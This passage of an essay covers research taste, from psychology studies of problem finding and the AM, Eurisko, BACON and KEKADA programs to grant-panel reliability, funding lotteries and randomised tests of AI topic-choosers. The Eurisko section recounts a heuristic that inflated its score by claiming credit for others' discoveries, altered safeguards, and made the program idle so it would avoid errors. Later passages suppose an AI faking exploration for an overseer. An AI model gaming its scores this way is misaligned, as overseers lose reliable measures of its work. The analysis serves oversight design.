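Most research in this area measures both traits once in the same people, so it can't show whether finding a better problem improved anyone's work or whether people who are good at one are simply good at the other. To find out, researchers would have to pick people at random, make them reconsider the problem before starting, and compare their work with everyone else's.

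### What "a distinct ability" means

When psychologists call an ability distinct, they are making a claim about patterns in test scores. Scores on different tests of the ability should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of anything else. They should also predict something that the other tests don't. Distinct abilities can still be correlated, as height and weight are.

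The Chicago measures agree poorly with one another, so problem finding looks more like several habits than one ability. The three scores from before drawing had correlations between 0.22 and 0.48. Of the three correlations among the drawing-stage scores, two were close to zero and the third was 0.44. The combined scores for the two stages correlated at only 0.34, so a student who explored before drawing often stopped exploring once he had started.

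Whether problem finding differs from problem solving is harder to settle, because noisy tests make any two abilities look separate. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.44 will be measured as 0.22. Abdulla found an average correlation of 0.20 between tests of problem finding and problem solving. If the two were the same ability, the true correlation would be 1, and the tests would need reliabilities of only about 0.2 to produce that result. That is very poor, though a single Chicago judge's ratings of craftsmanship were hardly more reliable. So problem finding and problem solving are probably not the same ability. But Abdulla included only problem-solving tests that call for many different ideas, which leaves out the exam-style problems that should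 differ most from problem finding.

That kind of test measures divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas on request, such as a list of square things. Problem finding overlaps with divergent thinking, and some scoring methods increase the overlap. Arlin scored the questions that 60 women in their last year of college asked about a problematic situation, and found that the quality of the questions, but not their number, was related to some parts of divergent thinking. Artley and colleagues defined quality and number in the same way and found the reverse. Their 84 students' creativity scores correlated at 0.47 with the number of questions and at −0.07 with the quality. A person who asks many questions hasn't necessarily picked a good one, and the same is true of an AI that lists many research topics.

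The remaining requirement is that problem finding predict something that intelligence and divergent thinking don't. The 1971 paper adjusted for neither. Earlier meta-analyses by Kim put the correlation between creativity and IQ at 0.17, and between creative achievement and divergent thinking at 0.22. Problem finding therefore predicts creativity about as well as the older tests do, but this doesn't establish whether it adds to them. The most direct support for treating it as separate is a 1991 study by Okuda, Runco and Berger, who reported that it was the best predictor of creative accomplishments among their measures.

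How closely solving problems and posing them are linked may also depend on training. Cai and Hwang compared pupils in China and the United States and found a much stronger link between the two abilities in mathematics among the Chinese pupils. Results about people are therefore a poor basis for assuming that an AI system can be good at one without being good at the other, and tests such as *TasteVal* have to check this in AI systems directly.

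### From a still life to a research topic

Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels left open whether their result would hold in science. The later average of 0.16 for science and mathematics suggests that it does, weakly, but some of the evidence comes from schoolchildren and is inconsistent. Hoover found correlations between 0.31 and 0.41 among 40 gifted children aged about ten, whereas an earlier study of gifted ninth-graders by Hoover and Feldhusen found correlations mostly close to zero. Devising a hypothesis in a test is also very different from committing a laboratory to a topic for a year.

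Rostan's 1994 study comes closest to working science. It tested 80 male artists and scientists, half of them critically acclaimed and the other half competent professionals. The acclaimed men spent a larger share of their time finding the problem. But they had won acclaim before the test, and success may have given them the confidence to take their time.

The art students' choice was easier in some ways than the health institute's. They could easily pick up a prism and put it down again, and they saw the finished drawing soon afterwards. The institute cannot try out research on gut bacteria, flu and malaria so quickly. An artist's problem can also be private. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi describe one artist who built battery-driven blades that moved around a room, and they connect the blades with his feeling that his father threatened his development. Nobody else had to share that problem,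 but an institute spending public money has to choose questions that matter to other people and that somebody can answer.

An overseer could still adapt the method by counting how many topics an AI looked into before it settled on one, and checking how closely it examined each, much as the psychologists counted the objects a student touched. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warned, however, against concluding that touching many objects causes originality. A system that had learned its overseer valued exploration could look into a hundred topics and then pick the one it had favoured from the start.

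## AM, Eurisko and BACON: early programs and where their problems came from

Anyone can read the rule a computer program uses to pick its next topic, whereas an observer could only guess why an art student picked up the prism. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that chose its own work in elementary mathematics. In his thesis, also called *AM* (Lenat, 1976), he explains that he wanted a science whose activities had no specific goal. AM had no theorem to prove and no list of ideas to find.

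### How AM ranked its tasks

Lenat started AM with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and no knowledge of numbers or proof. Each concept was a form with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, worth and so on, most of them empty at the start. He also wrote 242 heuristics, each an if-then rule that could fill a slot, create a concept or propose a new task. One of them proposed generalising any concept that had very few examples.

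A task was a small piece of work such as "fill in examples of sets". At a typical moment AM had about 4,000 tasks open to it, and Lenat estimated that only about six would look reasonable to a person watching. AM therefore kept a list, the agenda, of tasks that some heuristic had proposed, with the reasons for each. Every reason had a rating R between 0 and 1,000, and AM ranked the tasks by

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …)/1,000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C),

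where A is the worth of the type of action, F the worth of the slot and C the worth of the concept. The first factor could not exceed 1. In Lenat's example, the task is to check the examples of prime numbers, and four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 make the first factor 0.648. Checking is worth 100, examples are worth 700 and primes are worth 800, so the bracket comes to 630 and the priority to 408. AM always ran the task with the highest priority, for a number of seconds equal to about a tenth of its score, and then looked at the list again.

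Lenat called the formula an ad hoc guess and found that its exact form hardly mattered. The ratings mattered more. They came from small formulas that Lenat wrote by hand, and AM could not write its own. For example, if AM compared 244 random pairs of lists and found only two pairs equal, the heuristic for rare concepts would propose generalising equality. The proposal's rating would be three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242/2 = 363.

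### From divisors to prime numbers

AM defined the natural numbers at task 44 and multiplication at task 57. In task 65, it looked for examples of a concept it had just created, the set of all divisors of a number, and worked out 26 of these sets. AM had a heuristic for isolating the inputs that lead an operation to extreme results, so task 66 was to look at numbers with very few divisors. AM found no number without divisors, and only 1 had a single divisor. It found 24 numbers with two divisors, such as 13, and 11 with three, such as 49.

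All the numbers with three divisors were perfect squares. Task 67 was to examine their square roots, and every root had exactly two divisors. AM estimated the chance of coincidence at less than one in a thousand and raised the worth of the concepts involved. The worth of numbers with two divisors rose from 100 to 600, and the user told AM to call them primes. The worth of numbers with three divisors rose from 200 to 700, so at that moment AM ranked the squares of primes above the primes.

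AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of a unique collection of primes, and it predicted that this would be useful. It also reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the eighteenth century. AM called this one "cute but useless". It was applying Lenat's rule that a conjecture is useful if it involves the operation that first produced the concept. Primes came from division, so the rule counted facts about multiplying them as useful, but not facts about adding them. Lenat agreed with the verdict, but he had written the rule himself, so his agreement was not an independent check.

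Next AM defined the numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way. It found 11 of them, found no pattern and stopped studying them. Lenat then reran the session with a user who told AM to continue, and AM found that the odd ones are exactly the primes plus 2. The result is minor, since an odd number can only be the sum of two primes if one of them is 2. But the rerun let Lenat see what an abandoned project would have produced, which is rarely possible with human researchers.

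### Where AM stalled

AM reached about 300 concepts before it ran out of time or memory, and its choices got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. It defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties of it, and dropped it. It never mastered remainders or the idea that one number can be greater than another, and its progress in number theory stopped.

Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he called "compiled hindsight" because they summarise what worked for people who had already explored a field. He later proposed this as a general account of where heuristics come from in *The Nature of Heuristics*. AM could create the concept of a prime but hardly any heuristics suited to primes, so it had to judge its new concepts largely by rules Lenat had written for older ones.

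Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that letting AM explore heuristics as one more field had seemed a straightforward remedy. It proved difficult, which led them to a different explanation of AM's earlier success. They credited much of it to Lisp, the language in which Lenat had written AM's concepts. A Lisp test for whether two lists are equal compares the first item of each, then applies itself to the remaining items. If AM deletes that comparison, the test checks only whether the lists have the same length, and AM had reached numbers through just such a generalisation of equality. Short Lisp programs are so close to elementary mathematics that small changes often produce a meaningful concept. The heuristics were longer programs, and small changes to them usually produced nonsense.

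On this explanation, AM appeared to choose well partly because good topics were common in the area it searched. A person with ordinary judgment can build a good record in the same way, by entering a field at the right time. An overseer who sees only the record would credit it to the chooser's judgment.

### How much of the taste was Lenat's

Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* arranges learning programs on a scale from rote learning to independent theory formation and places AM toward the independent end. Outsiders found that placement hard to assess. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AI researchers built impressive programs without stating clearly what theory the programs contained, and that AM's techniques were obscure. Lenat's thesis lists the heuristics in condensed English, which makes it hard to tell how much the code behind a one-line rule did. Dietterich, a computer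 scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

In one of Lenat's experiments, AM alternated between its top-ranked task and a random one. It took about twice as long, and the person watching no longer thought it a rational researcher. One would expect that slowdown if the random tasks achieved nothing, so the ranking was probably helping AM choose productive tasks.

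But much of the ranking reflected Lenat's own taste. To explain where heuristics could come from, he worked backwards from known discoveries. His first example was the rule about extreme results, which he derived by asking how anyone might have thought of prime numbers. A program that contains this rule has a good chance of finding primes. AM's name for them was roughly "divisors-of-inverse-of-doubleton", so a reader had to know about primes already to recognise the famous idea. Lenat also tidied the wording of the published session and cut tasks he considered tangential or boring, although he found about half of the cut tasks interesting in themselves.

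Still, the heuristics were useful for more than rediscovering primes. The rule about extremes also led AM to pairs of sets with no members in common and to numbers with unusually many divisors. Those numbers prompted Lenat to do some mathematics of his own, though Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them decades earlier. When Lenat added concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there. It could apply Lenat's standards in areas he had not planned for, but it was still relying on his standards.

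Lenat also oversaw AM, and few overseers have been able to see so clearly how a system chose its work. He could watch every task, read the reasons for it and interrupt to ask for more. The ratings attached to those reasons determined the task's priority, whereas a scientist's proposal may give reasons that did not influence the choice. But his main advantage was that he already knew most of the mathematics AM was finding.

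### Eurisko and the heuristic that took the credit

*EURISKO* describes AM's successor, which Lenat built to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as concepts, with a slot for their worth, so one heuristic could rate or rewrite another. Lenat applied it to several fields, including the war game Traveller, and in 1981 a fleet that Eurisko had helped design won a national tournament. He had reviewed its results about every twelve hours of computing, removing rules he thought bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent.

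A heuristic gained worth when it contributed to a valuable discovery, and Eurisko relied more on heuristics of high worth. One of the first heuristics it created soon reached almost the maximum score, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Suppose ten heuristics make one discovery each, worth 50 points, and an eleventh discovers nothing but adds its name to all ten discoveries. The eleventh ends up with 500 points, ten times as many as any of the others.

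Lenat found such problems hard to prevent because the heuristics could also modify any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not change it. On other mornings he found that Eurisko had stopped working overnight. It had changed its rules so that avoiding errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing.

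An overseer would normally check a system like this by asking whether the topic it chose had the highest score. This check is nearly worthless once the system can affect the scores, because a high score may result from either a good topic or successful interference. Selection makes the problem worse, since a system that tries many variants and keeps the highest scorers will keep those that interfere, and adding a name to a list is much easier than discovering something. Lenat investigated the heuristic because its score was so high. If it had claimed credit for only one discovery in five, it would have had 100 points in the example and might have been mistaken for a good heuristic.

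A chooser can also influence its scores without breaking any rule. AM gave a bonus to tasks that resembled the one it had just finished, and a concept's worth usually rose because AM had worked on it or on something related. Topics AM neglected therefore kept low scores, which seemed to justify the neglect. Lenat also admitted that AM counted a reworded reason as a new one. If a task's only reason has a rating of 500 and a heuristic adds a paraphrase with the same rating, the task's priority rises by 41 percent. Locking the scoring formula would not prevent any of this, because AM was applying the formula correctly. Developers who train today's models on a score for research taste face the same difficulty.

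### BACON and KEKADA

Simon built BACON with Pat Langley and other colleagues. Its programmers chose the topic and gave it a table of measurements, and it looked for a law that fitted them. The simplest version used three main rules. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it calculated their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported that as a law.

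The table below applies these rules to modern figures for four planets. D is a planet's average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is the length of its year in Earth years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
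| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (D) and the length of its year (P) rise together, so BACON calculates D/P. This falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant. This is Kepler's third law, that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Anyone can check it on a planet that was not in BACON's data. Saturn, with a distance of 9.54 and a year of 29.46, also gives 1.00.

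Liu (1996) reports that BACON also recovered Ohm's law when it had the correct heuristics and data. But somebody had to decide to give it each planet's distance from the sun together with the length of its year. If they had given it the planets' colours instead of their distances, there would have been no law for it to find.

KEKADA, which Deepak Kulkarni and Simon described in 1988, went further by choosing which experiments to follow up. It reconstructed the work in the early 1930s that led the biochemist Hans Krebs to discover how the liver makes urea. KEKADA attached an expectation to each experiment and treated any result that violated it as a new problem. When liver tissue produced far more urea than expected in the presence of the amino acid ornithine, KEKADA made the effect its next topic and proposed experiments to explain it.

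Surprise is easier to check than most measures of interest, because an overseer can compare the result with an expectation recorded beforehand. But it is a crude measure, because a contaminated sample can give a surprising result, and a system with little knowledge will predict poorly, so many results will count as surprising. Kulkarni and Simon compared KEKADA's path with the historical record of Krebs's research, but they had written its heuristics knowing where that research led. The comparison therefore supports their account of how Krebs worked, while it is much weaker evidence that following surprises would help with a question nobody has answered.

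### The 1988 exchange

Csikszentmihalyi attacked Simon's view of discovery in an article on motivation and creativity. Simon replied in 1988, and Csikszentmihalyi answered him in the same journal. According to Liu, the original article argued that finding the problem is the critical step in a discovery, that the problem, method and solution are all unknown at the start, and that recognising the solution and proving it to others are among the hardest parts.

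Csikszentmihalyi answered that BACON's programmers gave it data they already knew contained regularities, along with ready-made rules for describing them. A bright high school student with the same help could find the same laws, he argued, and nobody would call the student creative. He wanted a program that could develop its own heuristics, rank problems by interest and importance, and refuse a problem. He pointed out that thousands of researchers were presumably as well trained as Alexander Fleming, but Fleming was the one who bothered to inspect some leftover dishes and found penicillin.

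Simon held that creativity is "problem solving of a normal kind". Krebs had a new academic post, and his problem was to design a research programme. He could do this with ordinary heuristics, such as using any comparative advantage he had and watching for results that violated his expectations. In the retrospective that Mind Hacks discussed, Simon also says that designing experiments and inventing instruments seem to use the same general processes as choosing a chess move or diagnosing a patient.

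He had already taken the objection seriously in 1962, when he and two colleagues wrote that "perhaps the real creativity lies in the problem selection". They added that their theorem-proving program, Logic Theorist, had some power to select problems, because it could choose intermediate theorems to prove on the way to its goal. Liu replies that such programs find only subproblems of a problem they already have.

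Csikszentmihalyi asked Simon whether every academic who needs a research programme therefore finds a creative problem. This is a weak reply, because choosing a chess move is problem solving even though many players who need a good move fail to find one. His complaint about borrowed heuristics would also count against Krebs, who had learned his methods from other people. AM had already done part of what Csikszentmihalyi was asking for when it ranked its own topics by interest. These programs support Simon's claim that a search by ordinary means can pick a problem.

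Csikszentmihalyi was right about BACON, however, and his objection applies in a weaker form to the programs that did choose their own problems. Each needed a measure of what was worth pursuing, and people supplied it, as ratings in AM and as surprise in KEKADA. Simon also took such a measure for granted when he described Krebs, because he didn't explain how Krebs was to tell a good research programme from a poor one. Csikszentmihalyi added that following rational steps toward a goal doesn't make the goal reasonable, and gave the example of building a bomb that could destroy the planet.

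His conditions for a creative program would make it harder to oversee. He wanted a computer that could override its own programs and develop its own heuristics. Eurisko had some of that freedom, and Lenat had to take part of it away to keep the scores meaningful.

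## Grant panels and grant lotteries: how well people choose research for others

Unlike Lenat with AM, grant panels have to judge research before anyone knows the results. Their members read other scientists' proposals and advise a funder which to pay for. Someone overseeing an AI that chose research problems would be in much the same position. Funders have kept panels' scores for decades, so there are good records of how well people do this job.

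### Bernal, Polanyi and the planning of science

People in Britain argued about whether research should be directed centrally long before they had data on whether anyone could do it. J. D. Bernal, a physicist and Marxist, made the fullest case for planning in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). According to *Selling science short*, in Times Higher Education, the planners wanted priorities to be set by people with a wide knowledge of both science and social needs, and did not want to run science like the civil service. Bernal's book drew Michael Polanyi into a long dispute. Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, adds that a visit to the Soviet Union in 1935 had also made a strong impression on Polanyi.

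In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compares research to a group of people putting together a jigsaw puzzle. They finish fastest if each person can see the whole puzzle and watches for the next piece they can add. If one person directs the work, the group can do no better than that person would alone. Polanyi also thought that nobody could plan for the practical benefits of research. On a BBC programme in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for the theory of relativity, though the first atomic bombs exploded within months.

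Polanyi's main evidence against central direction began the same year, when the Royal Society asked its committees to list neglected subjects. He sat on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. He concluded that no central authority could improve on what scientists do unprompted, but one exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Polanyi's system also relied on judges, since he wanted grants to go to the scientists and subjects that scientific opinion considered most promising. He acknowledged that no scientist can judge more than a small part of science. But each can also judge neighbouring fields, and he thought these overlaps were enough to spread common standards from astronomy to medicine. He admitted that the system works only as far as scientific opinion can recognise merit and promise, and researchers have since measured how well it does so.

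### How far reviewers agree

If scientists share standards, two reviewers of the same proposal should usually give it similar marks. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues tested this by reproducing the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In their study, published in 2018, 43 reviewers marked 25 real proposals and showed no agreement. The usual measure of agreement is reliability, the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the proposals. Pier's team estimated it at 0, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different marks for the same number of weaknesses.

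All 25 proposals had already won funding, however, so they were probably close in quality. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) analysed NIH applications of every quality and found that the average of three reviewers' marks had a reliability above 0.6. When they kept only the better applications, the estimate fell to zero. But they selected those applications using the same marks whose agreement they were measuring, which by itself lowers the estimate. Other reviewers had chosen Pier's proposals for funding, so this comparison doesn't fully explain her result. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, and agreement was still low.

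The largest of these studies comes from Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and found that a single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging helps, by the formula

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one review and n is the number of reviewers. To reach 0.75, which researchers often count as good, the four funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers for each application. They had between three and five.

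Training the reviewers would probably not close this gap. Reviewers' stable habits, such as harshness, accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest depended on the proposal or on how a particular reviewer reacted to it. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected specialists in a proposal's subject to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed roughly 15 percent more. They may have received the most complex applications. Even so, an overseer can't assume that specialists will agree more about an AI's choices.

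Reviewers agree more often about bad applications than about good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about funding in 81 to 82 percent of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent for the top-scoring ones.

A conference can test agreement more directly by running its whole selection process twice. Cortes and Lawrence did this in 2014 as organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Two separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed on 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about three-quarters if they had chosen at random.

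The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of them, 35 percent less than they would have by chance. Given how many papers were accepted, each committee must again have rejected about half of the other's choices. These reviewers could read finished papers with results, whereas a grant panel sees only a plan.

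Agreement between reviewers also doesn't prove good judgment. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Finding out whether reviewers are right requires comparing their scores with what happened afterwards.

### Whether the marks predict results

An NIH panel sees the applicant's record and a written plan, which ran to 25 pages for most of the period researchers have studied. Up to three members score each application first, and the panel drops the weakest 40 to 50 percent without discussing them. All the members then discuss and score the rest. NIH converts the average score into a percentile, where 0 is best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

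In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these percentiles with the later output of 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants from the same panel and year, those with a percentile about ten points worse received 20 percent fewer citations. After they adjusted for the applicants' publications, experience, earlier grants and institutions, the difference was still 15 percent. Grants with worse percentiles also produced 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer patents. The panels therefore seem to have noticed something in the proposals that a list of the applicant's achievements would not show.

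Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the percentile accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in citations. When a grant with above-median citations was compared with one below the median, the more cited grant had the better percentile only 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile, 334 produced no citations.

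The two results are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, so a 15 percent difference is about 43 citations. The standard deviation across grants was much larger, at 574. An average gain of 43 citations per grant matters to a funder that awards thousands of them, but an overseer deciding on a single proposal learns very little from its score.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of the evidence, suggests that panels can identify the top 2 percent of applications and the weak ones, but can't rank those in between, where the funding cutoff usually falls. The review also raises the possibility that panels' success at identifying the very best applications reflects the applicants' fame, because established scientists attract both good marks and citations. Li and Agha's adjustments make it unlikely that fame explains the whole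 relationship between marks and citations, though they could not measure every kind of reputation.

### Why following only the winners misleads

Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, so they may understate how well the panels predict. Suppose that marks and eventual worth both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications. Among the top fifth by mark, the correlation will be only about 0.26, because the panel has already used most of its information to select those applications and their marks differ much less. A weak correlation among funded grants is therefore compatible with a panel that was good at rejecting weaker applications.

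Among the roughly 1 percent of grants in Li and Agha's data with percentiles worse than 50, the relationship reversed, and grants with worse marks earned more citations. NIH officials had funded these grants out of order, presumably because they saw merit the panel had missed, so studying them alone would give a misleading picture of how well marks predict citations.

Comparing winners with losers doesn't solve the problem, because the money itself helps a laboratory produce research. A rejected proposal may also never become a project.

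Conference papers are easier to track than grant proposals because they exist whether or not a committee accepts them. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that those with higher review scores later earned more citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations was only 0.05. The narrower range of scores among accepted papers could explain part of this, but the committees still seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Overseers with the same abilities could safely veto an AI's worst proposals, but they would have little basis for overruling its choice among the good ones.

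### What happens to novel proposals

Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues ran a real grant competition at a leading research university to see how reviewers treat new ideas. They randomly assigned 142 reviewers to 150 proposals, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. They reported in 2016 that reviewers gave lower marks to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Because the assignment was random, this can't be merely because novel proposals went to harsher reviewers. But the lower marks don't prove that the reviewers were wrong, since novel projects may fail more often.

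Averaging reviewers' marks can add to the disadvantage. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically take a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from everyone. Suppose three reviewers give a safe proposal 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and an unusual one 10, 8 and 2. The unusual proposal loses by 6.7 to 7, although two of the three reviewers preferred it.

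A funder could instead favour proposals that divide the reviewers. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* tested this idea on 227 biomedical grants, which had a median of ten reviewers. Grants with better average marks tended to have more citations, but disagreement made no difference. However, these grants were the winners among 2,063 applications, and a proposal that sharply divided its reviewers would seldom have had a good enough average to win. The researchers could not follow the other 1,836 applications, which would have provided the best evidence about divisive proposals.

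### Funders that draw lots

Because the marks are weak predictors, Fang and Casadevall argue in *Research Funding* for a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and a draw decides among the rest. Li and Agha's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on citations. Suppose a funder can pay for half of the applications in the top fifth. Choosing by marks would give its grants an average percentile of 5, while drawing lots would give an average of 10, which corresponds to about 8 percent fewer citations. In return, reviewers would no longer spend time on fine distinctions, and a novel proposal that passed the first check would have the same chance as any other.

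Several funders already use a draw for some of their awards.

| Funder | Scheme | What reviewers decide | What the draw decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Research Council of New Zealand | Explorer Grants, from 2013 | Which proposals are workable and could transform their field | Which of these win |
| Volkswagen Foundation, Germany | Experiment!, from 2017 | Which proposals are good enough, and which are the jury's favourites | Which of the others also win |
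| Swiss National Science Foundation | All schemes, from 2021 | A ranking of the proposals | Which win among those too close to the funding line to separate |
| British Academy | Small Research Grants, from 2022 | Which proposals pass a quality threshold | Which of these win |

The Swiss foundation uses the draw most sparingly. Its statisticians estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, to allow for disagreement between reviewers. The foundation funds proposals whose range lies clearly above the funding line and rejects those whose range lies clearly below it. Only proposals whose range includes the line can go into the draw.

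Evaluations have mostly measured whether applicants accept a draw and who wins it. In a survey of applicants to the New Zealand scheme, 63 percent of the 126 who replied approved of the draw and 25 percent opposed it. Support was higher among winners. Most said the draw had not changed how long they spent on their application. The British Academy reported that after it introduced its draw, applications rose and winners came from a wider range of backgrounds and institutions. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed.

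These findings don't show whether a draw leads to better or worse research. The Volkswagen Foundation's scheme allows the most direct comparison, because its jury and its draw selected projects from the same applications. But it funded far too few projects to show whether the jury's choices or the draw's led to exceptional results more often.

### Random funding as a test of a chooser

A draw can also show what would have happened to projects that a chooser passed over, because chance alone decides which of them go ahead. Let Yᵢ be the worth of project i if somebody carries it out, and pᵢ the chance that the funder pays for it. Let Fᵢ be 1 if the funder does pay for it and 0 if not. The total worth of any set S of proposals can then be estimated as

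T(S) = Σ Fᵢ × Yᵢ / pᵢ,

where the sum covers every proposal in S. Each outcome is weighted by one over its chance of funding, so a project that had a 10 percent chance counts ten times, on behalf of the similar projects that lost the draw. Over many draws the estimate is right on average, because a project contributes Yᵢ/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a panel picks 20 of 100 proposals, and the funder gives each of the other 80 a 10 percent chance of funding by lottery, so about eight of them go ahead. Six of the panel's 20 projects succeed, and so does one of the eight. The panel's projects were certain to get money, so each counts once, and their success rate is 30 percent. The lottery projects each had a one in ten chance, so the one success counts ten times, which gives an estimate of ten successes among the 80 proposals, or 12.5 percent. The panel therefore appears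 to have chosen better than chance. The weighted estimate of the share of all 100 proposals that would succeed if funded is 16 percent. Without the weights, the estimate would be 25 percent, from seven successes in 28 projects.

The estimate is unstable because it is based on so few projects. If the successful project from the draw had failed, the estimate for the 80 would have been zero, and if one more had succeeded, it would have been 25 percent, almost as good as the panel's own picks.

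The same projects can test an AI that never controlled any money. Before the draw, the AI picks its own 20 proposals from the 100, and the funder locks the list away. Suppose the panel also picked eight of these, and three of the eight succeed. The AI's other 12 picks each had a 10 percent chance of funding, so perhaps one goes ahead. If it succeeds, it counts as 10 successes, and the AI's estimated total is 13 out of 20. If it fails, the total is 3. One round is clearly not enough, but the funder can combine many. It can also use the same projects to compare the AI with other AI systems, a second panel or a simple rule such as picking the applicant with the most citations.

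The method works only if every proposal has some chance of funding. The existing lotteries don't meet this condition, because reviewers remove some proposals before the draw. New Zealand's results can help compare choosers on the proposals that reached the draw, but they can't show whether reviewers rejected the best ones. The Swiss draw covers only proposals near the funding line.

The chooser must also have no influence over the draw or how success is measured, or it could inflate its score as Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic did. Any proposals the AI writes must enter the draw with everyone else's. The test measures only how good the choices are, so an AI would still pass if, among equally promising topics, it always favoured the one needing the most computing power.

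### How many projects the test needs

Many funders care most about rare breakthroughs, and these are the hardest outcomes to test. Suppose 2 percent of one chooser's projects lead to a breakthrough, compared with 1 percent of the projects in a random draw. The usual standards allow a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and require an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of projects needed on each side is then about

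n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

A common correction for small counts raises this to about 2,500, so roughly 2,400 finished projects on each side is a reasonable estimate. Even at that size, the chooser's projects would be expected to produce only 48 breakthroughs and the draw's projects 24.

In the example with 100 proposals, the draw funds about eight projects a round, so reaching 2,400 would take 300 rounds. Only a very large funder could do this in reasonable time. Li and Agha's data contain about 4,700 NIH grants a year. If NIH awarded a tenth of that number by lot, it would fund 2,400 projects in about five years and would then have to wait for the results. By then, the AI system under test would be long out of date.

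Testing choosers on more common outcomes takes fewer projects. In the earlier comparison of success rates of 20 and 10 percent, about 200 on each side were enough. But a funder that used this test would have to assume that someone who is good at picking sound projects is also good at finding the rare exceptional one. Running enough projects is less daunting where an AI can complete each one in a few hours, provided that the projects' worth also becomes clear quickly.

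### Decision markets

A funder could also ask many people or AI systems to bet on which projects would succeed. In a decision market, traders bet on how each project would turn out if it went ahead. The funder picks the project with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. The forecasts would combine what many traders know, and each trader would have money at stake.

But cancelling the bets gives traders a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the market gives project A a 30 percent chance of success and project B a 60 percent chance. One trader knows that A's real chance is 50 percent and that the forecast for B is correct. The market pays traders for bringing a forecast closer to the truth, measured by the squared error. If she raises A to 50 percent, the funder still picks B and cancels her bet, so she earns nothing. If she raises A to 61 percent, the funder picks A, the worse project.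 Her forecast is 11 points too high, but the old one was 20 points too low, so she can expect a profit.

Random funding removes this incentive. The funder gives every project at least a small chance of funding, whatever the market predicts, and divides each payment by that project's chance, as in the formula for testing a chooser. The trader's expected payment for a forecast about A is then the same whether or not A is the favourite, so her best strategy is to report 50 percent. The drawback is that some payments are large. If a project with a 1 percent chance is funded, the funder must pay 100 times as much for a correct forecast about it as if funding had been certain. The funder can reduce these payments only by giving unpromising projects a better chance, which means paying for more of them.

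## AI research ideas judged before and after they were carried out

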